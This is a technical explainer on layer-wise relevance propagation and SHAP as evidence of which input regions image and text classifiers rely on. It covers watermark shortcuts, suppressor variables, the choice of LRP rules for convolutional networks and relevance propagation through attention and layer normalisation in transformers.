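# Relevance propagation and SHAP as evidence of what a model uses

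## What it means for a model to use part of its input

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a trained machine-learning model. Given one input, such as a photograph, they score each part of it for its contribution to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP are two well-known families of these methods. LRP traces the output backward through a neural network to the input. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

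People often add up the attribution scores over a region. If the pixels of a hospital's marker hold 30% of the total on a chest X-ray, they may report that the model bases 30% of its diagnosis on the marker. They usually suspect that a trained model's predictions come from a watermark or the background, or that they do not come from the lesion. What they can conclude from the maps depends on what they mean by "the model uses this region", which can be any of at least four different claims.

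### How an image or a text becomes a class score

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as a list of 49,152 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes them with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The results form a new grid, which the next layer filters. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger structures such as an ear or a wheel. The last layer computes one weighted sum per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

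A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are square patches of an image, or words and pieces of words in a text. It represents each token as a vector of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, so information from one patch can reach any other in a single step. The network computes the weights afresh for each input. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes how vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2 then compress the image into one global vector, which is either an extra token, called the "CLS" token, or the average of the last layer's tokens. A small classifier computes the class scores from that vector.

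Attribution methods explain one number at a time, usually the logit of one class. The logit is a cleaner target than the probability because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the evidence for "cat" fell. The method produces an attribution map, which gives one score to each input feature (a pixel, a patch or a word). A positive score counts toward the class and a negative one against it. For images, software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the input.

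In a linear model, the simplest case, the score is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Feature i contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains before turning to LRP. Setting xᵢ to zero lowers the score by that same amount, so a feature's contribution equals the effect of deleting it. In a deep network the two can differ, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting attribution maps.

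### Four claims behind one word

Someone who writes that a model uses a region may mean any of these:

1. Reliance: the output would change if someone changed the region's content and kept the rest of the input.

2. Computation: the region entered the computation of this output. Its values passed through the weights and activations and contributed something to the score.

3. Information: the region's content has a statistical association with the true label. A feature of this kind is informative, whether or not the model uses it.

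4. Learned rule: training left the model with a rule about such content, for instance that a certain mark means "dog".

A claim about reliance is a comparison between two inputs, while the claim about computation concerns a single run on one input. Whether a region is informative is a fact about the data, which one can establish without a model. A learned rule is stored in the weights and may go unused on most inputs.

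### One watermark, several kinds of use

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs and controlled which ones had a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a balanced version it was on half of each, and another version had no watermarks. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph (guessing gives 0.5).

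The networks trained on dog-linked marks reached 0.92 on new images with the same link, but only 0.79 when the mark was equally common on both animals. For these networks, all four claims are plausible. The mark is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes two origins for such cues. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds tending to appear on water. Others come from how people collected the data, for example when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature.

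The networks trained without any watermarks scored 0.90 on clean test images and 0.87 on the balanced, partly marked ones. Their score fell to 0.85 on test images with the mark mostly on dogs, which suggests that the mark tended to lower the dog score. Adding the mark evidently changed the outputs, so in that sense these networks relied on it. But they cannot have learned a rule about the mark, since they were trained without it, and in the balanced test set it carried no information about the animal.

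A model can even rely on a region that contributed nothing to the computation. If the corner where the mark usually sits is black, its pixel values are zero, so it adds nothing to the first layer's sums. Painting the mark there may still change the score sharply. This matters for any model that has learned to treat a missing mark as evidence. *Mark My Words* (2023) tested 20 networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection and found class logits that respond to the absence of Chinese-character watermarks.

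A well-known case from a real data set shows information without reliance. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag in a corner. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique built on statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep network. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the first model's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari turned "car" into "horse". The deep network's decision on the horse pictures stayed virtually unchanged without the tag. The tag was equally informative for both models, and the deep network's filters passed over its pixels as they did over all the others. Only the Fisher-vector model relied on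 it. (The deep network had a shortcut of its own. For aeroplanes it used the plain blue padding at the image borders, a region that a person would hardly count as content.)

A model can learn a rule without relying on it for a particular input. For example, a network trained on the dog-linked marks might end in a unit that outputs the larger of two pieces of evidence for "dog". If the face supplies 5 and the mark supplies 3 in one photograph, the score is 5 with or without the mark. The score does not depend on the mark here, but the network has still learned the rule and would use it if the dog turned its head away. A test that finds no effect from deleting the mark in one photograph therefore cannot rule out that the model has learned a shortcut.

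A claim that a model uses part of its input applies to a particular output, so a result for one class does not rule out the same use for other classes. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a standard CNN, uses Chinese-character watermarks to predict the ImageNet class "carton", whose training pictures often contain them. *Mark My Words* reports networks in which far more logits respond to such marks, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes in GoogLeNet.

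### The suppressor

A model can use the mark even in the balanced data, where the mark carries no information about the animal. A translucent logo over a dog's ear brightens the ear. A network that can estimate the brightening from the part of the logo over plain background can subtract it and recover the ear. The logo is then a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that helps a model remove noise from another feature.

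A two-feature example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows why a good model has to use an input that is uninformative on its own. In simplified form, let z be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let d be noise unrelated to the animal. The model receives x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d. The score x₁ − x₂ equals z and is always right, whereas the noise limits the accuracy of x₁ alone. x₂ alone gives no information about the animal, but raising it by 1 lowers the score by 1, an effect as large as that of x₁. An LRP attribution map will also show this effect, because x₂ has a weight of −1 and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that LRP scores reduce to the weights in linear models.

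It is hard to say whether the networks trained on balanced data subtracted the mark. They kept an AUROC of 0.89 on all three versions of the test images, which is equally consistent with networks that cancel the mark and networks that the mark never affected.

Some researchers would not call a suppressor important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. This requirement is right for a scientist looking for a biomarker, since a suppressor would lead her to pursue a signal with no link to the disease. But an auditor who wants to know whether the output changes with the watermark needs the suppressor to be listed. He should still be slow to remove it from the model because,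 as Clark and colleagues point out, doing so can reduce accuracy for no gain.

### Two ways to divide a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts from the output being explained and works backward one layer at a time to the pixels. Each neuron divides its score among the neurons that fed it, and under the basic rule each share is proportional to what that neuron sent forward. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The same procedure works on text, where every input variable receives a signed score for or against a given class (*What is relevant in a text document?*). LRP requires access to the network's weights and activations because it retraces the computation that produced the output.

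Basic SHAP needs only the ability to run the model. It compares outputs with features present and absent, so someone must first decide how to represent an absent feature, for instance by replacing missing pixels with a grey baseline. SHAP then adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Exact calculation requires 2ᵈ combinations for d features, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP methods approximate the values for images and text. The scores should sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.

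### What the sum leaves open

Bach and colleagues warned in the original relevance propagation paper that requiring a map's scores to add up to the output guarantees neither a unique explanation nor a meaningful one, and they gave a counterexample. Suppose a linear score of 2 is the sum of two terms, +5 and −3. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the size of the terms, regardless of sign, gives 1.25 and 0.75. These add up to 2, but the feature that lowered the class's score now appears to support the class.

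Even a sensible division of the score can mislead someone who reads each share as the model's reliance on that input. In the photograph example, the dog's face gives 5 points of evidence and the mark gives 3, the network outputs the larger number, and absent evidence counts as zero. If the face is added first, it contributes 5 and the mark contributes nothing. If the mark is added first, it contributes 3 and the face contributes 2. The Shapley values are the averages, 3.5 for the face and 1.5 for the mark. They sum to 5 and the mark gets 30% of the total, yet deleting the mark doesn't change the output. A backward rule that assigns the whole score to the winning input gives 5 and 0, which also sums to 5. That matches the effect of deleting the mark, but it doesn't show that the mark would keep the score at 3 if something covered the face.

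In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods, including SHAP, whose scores sum to the difference from the baseline and which, when a model adds together separate one-feature functions, score each feature using only its own function. For any score a feature might receive, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature (flat, rising or falling), a flexible enough class of models contains one with both. So without further assumptions about the model, a user with only the score can do no better than guess whether the output is sensitive to a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, one of the paper's examples.

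This is a worst case over every model in a flexible class, and trained networks may behave better. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on image classifiers, however, SHAP and the other methods tested were close to random guessing on such questions. The experiments used single pixels as features, so the result may not carry over to a region the size of a logo. LRP falls outside the theorem as stated, because its scores sum to the output itself and involve no baseline. The problem of learned rules still applies to LRP, though. Clark and colleagues found high LRP and SHAP scores on watermarks even in the networks trained without them. For questions about how an output would respond, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times on changed inputs.

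## Computing relevance propagation in a convolutional network

Computing an LRP map takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a graphics processor can compute hundreds of maps per second. Choosing a rule for each layer is harder, because different rules can give the same region scores that differ in size and even in sign.

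### From the logit back to the pixels

The forward pass classifies the image as usual, and the software keeps the activation of every neuron. The i-th input to neuron j has activation xᵢ, and the weight on the connection is wᵢⱼ. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j. The contributions and the bias add up to zⱼ, and the ReLU turns this sum into the neuron's activation, xⱼ = max(0, zⱼ).

The backward pass starts by giving the output being explained a relevance equal to its own value, f(x), and every other output a relevance of zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

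Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. In a convolutional layer, a neuron's inputs are the values under the filter at one position, so a pixel receives a share from every filter position that covers it.

This formula, now called LRP-0, is only one possibility, since Bach and colleagues required little more of a rule than conservation.

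### One neuron by hand

A neuron that computes ReLU(2a − b) with a = b = 1 receives contributions of 2 and −1 and outputs 1. If its relevance is also 1, LRP-0 gives 2 to a and −1 to b. The main alternatives divide the same relevance as follows. The sign ⁺ keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, and ⁻ does the reverse. Sums over k include all the inputs of neuron j and, except in the last row, its bias.

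| Rule | Share of Rⱼ that input i receives | Scores of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 2, −1 |
| LRP-ε | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε), or zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) if zⱼ is negative | 1.6, −0.8 (ε = 0.25) |
| LRP-γ | (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) | 4/3, −1/3 (γ = 1) |
| LRP-αβ | α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁻, with α − β = 1 | 1, 0 (α = 1, β = 0) |
| zᴮ (pixels only) | (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) | 1, 0 (pixel values from 0 to 1) |

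None of these pairs gives the effect of deleting each input. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and setting b to zero raises it from 1 to 2, so the two effects are 1 and −1. LRP-0 is right about b and doubles the effect of a. LRP-αβ with α = 1 is right about a and misses b. No rule that conserves relevance could match both, because 1 and −1 add up to 0 and the output is 1. (The neuron's Shapley values with a baseline of zero, 1.5 and −0.5, don't match either.)

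The input b acts like the suppressor in the earlier watermark example. An auditor who uses α = 1 and β = 0 may therefore find no relevance on a watermark even though the network subtracts it.

### What each rule does to noise and to negative evidence

LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions alike. When they nearly cancel, the denominator is small and the shares become very large. For example, contributions of 100 and −99 give shares of 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. LRP-ε with ε = 1 reduces these shares to 50 and −49.5, while a neuron whose contributions sum to 100 loses only about 1% of its relevance. The map becomes sparser and less noisy, but the total no longer includes the relevance that ε absorbs, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

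LRP-γ multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ, so negative evidence stays in the map but carries less weight. Samek and colleagues credit the rule to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Montavon, Binder and colleagues. As γ grows, the rule approaches LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan warn in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) that if γ is too small, the denominator can still come close to zero. For example, with γ = 0.5, contributions of 2 and −3 become 3 and −3, which sum to zero. The original contributions sum to −1, so a ReLU neuron with no bias would output zero and have no relevance to pass on, but a negative logit can have this problem.

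LRP-αβ divides the positive and the negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative evidence. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) favoured α = 2 and β = 1, which keeps some negative evidence and gives sharp, good-looking heatmaps. For the neuron above, this setting happens to agree with LRP-0. If the neuron is ReLU(10a − b) instead, its output is 9. LRP-0 then assigns 10 to a and −1 to b, while LRP-αβ assigns 18 and −9. The user's choice of β sets how much negative relevance each neuron passes on, however weak the negative evidence is. With α = 2, a neuron with no negative contributions passes on twice the relevance it received, because there is nothing to subtract.

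The sign convention also matters when comparing published settings. Bach and colleagues added the two terms and required α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the β in the table.

Binder and colleagues proved that the possible range of LRP-αβ scores does not depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike the range for gradients or LRP-ε. This helps when averaging maps over many altered copies of an image. They think it also explains why LRP maps change so little when researchers randomise a network's weights, which is a drawback.

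A black pixel has the value zero, so the other rules give it no relevance, even where its darkness matters. The zᴮ rule avoids this by measuring each pixel against the lowest and highest values it could have had, lᵢ and hᵢ. If a = 1 and b = 0 in the worked neuron, the output is 2, and the black pixel b receives a relevance of 2/3 because a bright b would have lowered the output. If the software rescales pixel values before the first layer, it must rescale l and h in the same way.

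### Relevance that the biases absorb

With a bias of 1, the neuron becomes ReLU(2a − b + 1). Its output at a = b = 1 is 2, and LRP-0 still gives 2 to a and −1 to b. The inputs therefore receive a total of 1, and the other 1 goes to the bias. Bach and colleagues showed that, in general, the inputs of a neuron receive Rⱼ · (1 − biasⱼ/zⱼ) under this rule. If the bias is negative, the inputs receive more than the output. With a bias of −0.5, for example, the output is 0.5 and the inputs still receive 1. A finished map can therefore add up to more or less than the logit even when the code is correct.

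Implementations that restore the total do so in different ways. Bach and colleagues allow the software to redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. Splitting the missing 1 evenly changes the scores to 2.5 and −0.5, but it also gives a share to inputs that contributed nothing, such as a black corner. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write the basic rule without the bias in the denominator, which gives 4 and −2. Three programs described as using the basic rule can therefore report 2, 2.5 or 4 for the same input, so a published score needs a note on how the software handled biases.

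### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The gradient of the logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes as that input changes. In a ReLU network, an LRP-0 map equals the gradient multiplied by the input, pixel by pixel. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this observation to Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016.

The proof works backward from the output. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation xⱼ, and suppose every neuron in some layer has relevance xⱼgⱼ. This is true of the output, where the relevance is f(x) and the gradient is 1. LRP-0 sends input i the amount

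(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · xⱼgⱼ

For an active neuron, xⱼ equals zⱼ, so the two cancel and leave xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. An inactive neuron has xⱼ = 0 and passes no relevance down. Adding up the shares gives xᵢ multiplied by the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and so on to the pixels. In the worked neuron, the gradients are 2 and −1 and both inputs are 1, so the scores are again 2 and −1. The argument fails for the version that leaves the bias out of the denominator.

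Applying LRP-0 to every layer thus provides no information beyond what an ordinary gradient provides. The gradient's noise also carries over into the map. In deep networks, the gradient can change erratically between nearly identical images even when the output hardly changes, a problem known as shattered gradients. Samek, Arras and colleagues would therefore use LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a CNN.

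### Pooling, batch normalisation and residual connections

Pooling layers shrink a grid by summarising small patches of it. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the rules above apply unchanged. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each patch, and LRP usually sends all the relevance back to that value, as in the earlier example of the dog's face and the mark.

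Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum z using statistics from the training data. After training these statistics are constants, so the layer computes s(z − m)/d + t for fixed numbers s, m, d and t. Before running LRP, practitioners usually fold this layer into the preceding convolution by multiplying the convolution's weights by s/d and replacing its bias with s(bias − m)/d + t, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Folding makes no difference to LRP-0, but it matters for LRP-γ and LRP-αβ, which treat positive and negative contributions differently. If s is negative, a contribution that is positive before the normalisation lowers the neuron's final value, and without folding these rules would favour the wrong inputs.

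Many newer CNNs, such as ResNet-50, have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The general form of LRP that Bach and colleagues gave covers any neuron that computes a function of a sum, so it covers residual additions. If the direct path carries 3 and the block adds −1, the sum is 2, and a relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. The software adds the relevance from the two paths at the point where they branched off. If the two paths nearly cancel, the shares become very large, and a stabiliser such as ε helps.

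A common programming mistake is to apply the deep-learning library's gradient rule to these additions. Many tools implement LRP by making the library send relevance backward in place of gradients. The library's rule for an addition copies the incoming value to both paths, which is correct for a gradient but can double the total relevance at every block. Transformers also have residual connections, and their attention and layer normalisation need further rules.

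### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network, and each rule had its own drawback. Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran a photograph of a cat and a dog through VGG16. Using LRP-0 in every layer produced maps too intricate to read. LRP-αβ with α = 1 produced clean maps, but those for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted much the same areas. A rule that favours positive contributions tends to highlight whatever activates the neurons, regardless of the class being explained.

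LRP-αβ can also reverse the signs in a relevance map when the logit is negative. Suppose the last layer computes 2a − 3b, which is −1 at a = b = 1. LRP-0 correctly assigns 2 to a and −3 to b. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP-αβ assigns −1 to a, even though a supports the class.

Practitioners therefore began to combine rules. The usual composite uses LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. At the pixels, it uses either the zᴮ rule or a flat rule that gives every input under the filter an equal share of the relevance. The rules in the top layers keep the explanations for different classes distinct, and those in the lower layers reduce noise. Samek, Arras and colleagues write that in a deep stack of convolutions it is hard to identify the positive or negative effect of a single pixel, and more practical to score groups of pixels by favouring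 positive contributions. They consider LRP-γ suitable for these layers too.

Until 2019, researchers justified composites by how the maps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues then measured the fraction of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the annotators' box around the object. They used about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs with CaffeNet, a fairly shallow CNN, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. "Small objects" are those whose box covers at most a quarter of the image.

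| Rules | VOC, small objects | VOC, all | ImageNet, small objects | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 0.307 | 0.532 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.306 | 0.539 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.236 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, in every layer | 0.163 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

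Composites do best on small objects in both datasets. Their advantage is slight when all ImageNet objects are included, and the composite with α = 1 scores just below plain LRP-αβ.

The measure also assumes that a good map puts its relevance on the object, which is right only if the networks base their decisions on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by painting over either the object or everything else with average colours. Hiding the object lowered the logit more, which supports the view that the networks rely mainly on the object, though they may also use the background. Anyone using these rules to look for a watermark in the background should be careful, since researchers came to prefer them partly because they put relevance on objects.

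Sixt and Landgraf argue that composites that use α = 1 have another limit. In the convolutional layers, the rule produces a fixed pattern that hardly depends on the later convolutions, and the fully connected layers can only strengthen or weaken parts of this pattern. If the last convolutional grid has 8 by 8 positions, the class can affect the map only at about that resolution. In a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a logo smaller than that would largely share its class-specific relevance with its surroundings.

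### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

The usual theoretical argument for these rules is deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point as its value there plus one term per input. Each term is the gradient with respect to that input at the reference point, multiplied by the input's difference from its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point, called a root point, the terms account for the whole output and can serve as scores.

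For the neuron ReLU(2a − b), different root points give different rules. Starting from a = b = 1, lowering a alone brings the output to zero at a = 1/2. Since a has moved by 1/2 and its gradient is 2, it scores 1, while b has not moved and scores 0. These are the scores for α = 1 and β = 0. A root at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3 gives the LRP-γ scores, 4/3 and −1/3, and a root at the origin gives the LRP-0 scores, 2 and −1.

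Deep Taylor decomposition applies a Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time, because good root points for an entire deep network are hard to find and the network's gradients are noisy. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation multiplied by a constant, so the relevance behaves like a rescaled ReLU neuron. Samek, Arras and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the supposed constant depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the influence of any single activation.

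Sixt and Landgraf reject this as a foundation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the network is linear and the gradient is constant. The expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, and they note that the rules do not guarantee that root points stay inside it. In a small network with random weights, all four rules they tested put some root points outside. This is a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

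Their other objection concerns the choice of root points. If the root points stay fixed within a region, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input, which it was meant to improve on. If they may vary with the input, a suitable choice can justify any map. This objection seems right. The theory explains where a rule could have come from, but it gives a user no reason to trust that rule over another. The objection doesn't affect how relevance is calculated, so a composite can still be useful if it passes empirical tests.

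*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives LRP-αβ without root points. It models the backward pass as a game between two players who choose paths through the network, and proves that in ReLU networks the LRP-αβ map follows from their equilibrium strategies. The proof covers all values of α and β that conserve relevance, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had justified only α = 1 and β = 0. The user still has to choose α and β, which determine how much negative evidence counts.

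### Checks that reveal an error

Theory does not settle which map is right, but whoever computes one should at least check that the program follows its rules. A quick test is to set every layer to LRP-0 and compare the map with gradient times input. In a ReLU network with the bias included in the denominators, the two should agree up to rounding. A larger difference usually means that the program handles a layer incorrectly, often a residual addition or a batch normalisation.

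To check the program with the rules actually in use, one can add up the relevance at each layer and compare the totals with the logit. Under LRP-0 the total should change only by what the biases absorb or inject, and under LRP-ε also by what ε absorbs. The program can compute both amounts separately and check that they explain the whole change. A total that doubles from one residual block to the next points to the copying mistake. With α = 2, a more modest rise may only mean that some neurons had no negative contributions. Matching totals don't prove that the map is right, because a program that sent all the relevance to the wrong pixels would also pass.

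Because some relevance is lost to biases, a region's percentage of the map can differ from its percentage of the logit. If the logit is 10, the map adds up to 6 and the watermark's pixels hold 3, then the watermark has 50% of the map but only 30% of the logit. When most of the logit has gone to the biases, a region can hold a large share of the map but account for little of the output.

The last step is to recompute the region's score with other defensible rules, such as the same composite with α = 1, with α = 2 and with LRP-γ. In the worked neuron, changing only the rule moved b's relevance from −1 to −1/3 to 0, or from evidence against the class to no evidence. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the share of relevance on small VOC objects rose from 0.163 with LRP-αβ (α = 1) in every layer to 0.306 with a composite that also used α = 1. If a watermark's share moves that much, the researcher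 should report the range of values and the rules that produced them.

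## Computing relevance propagation in a transformer

A transformer contains many linear layers, and the rules for convolutional networks apply to those unchanged. The rules don't cover attention or layer normalisation, where the network computes some of its multipliers from the input. A program that ignores this difference can, without any error message, produce a map whose scores add up to zero. Researchers have proposed several fixes, and a patch's score can differ in size and even in sign depending on the fix.

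### Multipliers that depend on the input

In a convolution, the weight wᵢⱼ is the same for every image, so the product xᵢwᵢⱼ clearly belongs to input i. Attention has no such fixed weights. Each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value, by multiplying its own vector by three learned matrices. To update token j, an attention head takes the dot product of j's query with every token's key and divides by a constant. The softmax function turns the resulting scores sᵢⱼ into attention weights pᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 over all tokens i. The head then outputs a weighted sum of the values:

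yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ vᵢ

Both factors in each product pᵢⱼvᵢ, the attention weight and the value, depend on the input. A patch can affect yⱼ both through its value and through its key, which can raise the patch's own attention weight and lower the weights of other patches. The basic LRP rule does not determine how to divide the credit for the product between the weight and the value.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's features from each feature and divides the result by their standard deviation. It computes both statistics separately for every token, so practitioners cannot fold it into a neighbouring layer as they do with batch normalisation.

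Many transformers also replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, so the proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input no longer holds. LRP programs usually pass the relevance through GELU unchanged, which is called the identity rule.

### Why the total falls to zero

The simplest approach would be to use gradient times input for the whole network. Layer normalisation makes this fail. Doubling all of a token's features doubles their deviations from the mean and also doubles their standard deviation, so the normalised token stays the same. Let g(x) be the logit as a function of the features x that enter the normalisation. Then g(cx) = g(x) for every positive number c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

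Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. It is zero whatever the logit is and whatever layers come afterwards.

Suppose a simplified normalisation divides a vector by its length, so that its first output is x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²). With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the output is 3/5, or 0.6. The gradients are 0.128 and −0.096, and multiplying each by its input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. If the program treats the length 5 as a constant, the output becomes x₁/5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.

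Real layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a layer passes back a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000.

A residual connection around the normalisation still carries relevance along its direct path. But the last normalisation before the classifier often has no bypass, and the logit's total relevance becomes zero there. If the rules for all the earlier layers conserve relevance, the relevance at each of those layers also sums to zero. Individual pixels can still receive large positive and negative scores, so the heatmap may look normal.

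Attention also breaks conservation, though less predictably. Under a simplifying assumption (that the scores and token vectors average to zero under the attention weights), Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input changes the total by

2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(s, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

Here Covⱼ is the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, weighted by the attention of token j. The network computes the scores from those vectors, so this term is rarely zero. Some heads therefore receive too much relevance and others too little.

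### Holding the attention weights fixed

Early explanations of transformers often displayed the attention weights. These weights show which tokens a head attended to, but they leave out the size of the values and are usually not specific to a class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined LRP scores with attention maps and their gradients in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). Arras, Puri and colleagues write in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that this method does not conserve relevance within the attention layer, restores the total by rescaling afterwards, and can be numerically unstable.

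Ali and colleagues proposed a simpler repair. While computing the explanation, the program treats every attention weight as a constant. The head then becomes an ordinary linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, and LRP-0 applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

All the relevance follows the value path, and none reaches the queries or keys. In layer normalisation, the program likewise treats the standard deviation as a constant. The layer then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, and both operations are linear.

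Relevance propagation in a transformer can use the ordinary backward pass. Deep-learning libraries have a command, often called "detach", that makes them treat a computed quantity as a constant when they take gradients. The programmer detaches the attention weights and the standard deviations, then computes gradient times input. Detaching does not change the network's outputs. The identity rule for GELU can be implemented the same way by writing the activation as its input multiplied by a detached ratio of output to input.

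The value-path rule treats the attention pattern as fixed when explaining an output. If a watermark affects the output only by diverting attention from the dog's face, the rule assigns it no relevance.

### Passing relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, try to explain the attention pattern as well. As Arras and colleagues set out the method, it adds a rule for products and a rule for the softmax. When a layer multiplies a and b, each factor receives half of the relevance:

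Rₐ = R_b = R/2

Half of the relevance of pᵢvᵢ therefore goes to the value and half to the attention weight. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the scores:

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ))

The query and the key behind each score divide its relevance equally, by the product rule.

The softmax rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone, and it does not conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. If all the scores are zero, the softmax still outputs equal positive weights, so part of its output does not come from the scores. A bias in a linear layer absorbs relevance for the same reason.

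A weakness of the product rule is that its result depends on how the programmer writes a formula. In the product abc, a program that first multiplies a by b gives half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b. A program that first multiplies b by c gives half to a, even though it computes the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) criticises AttnLRP's treatment of products for this reason.

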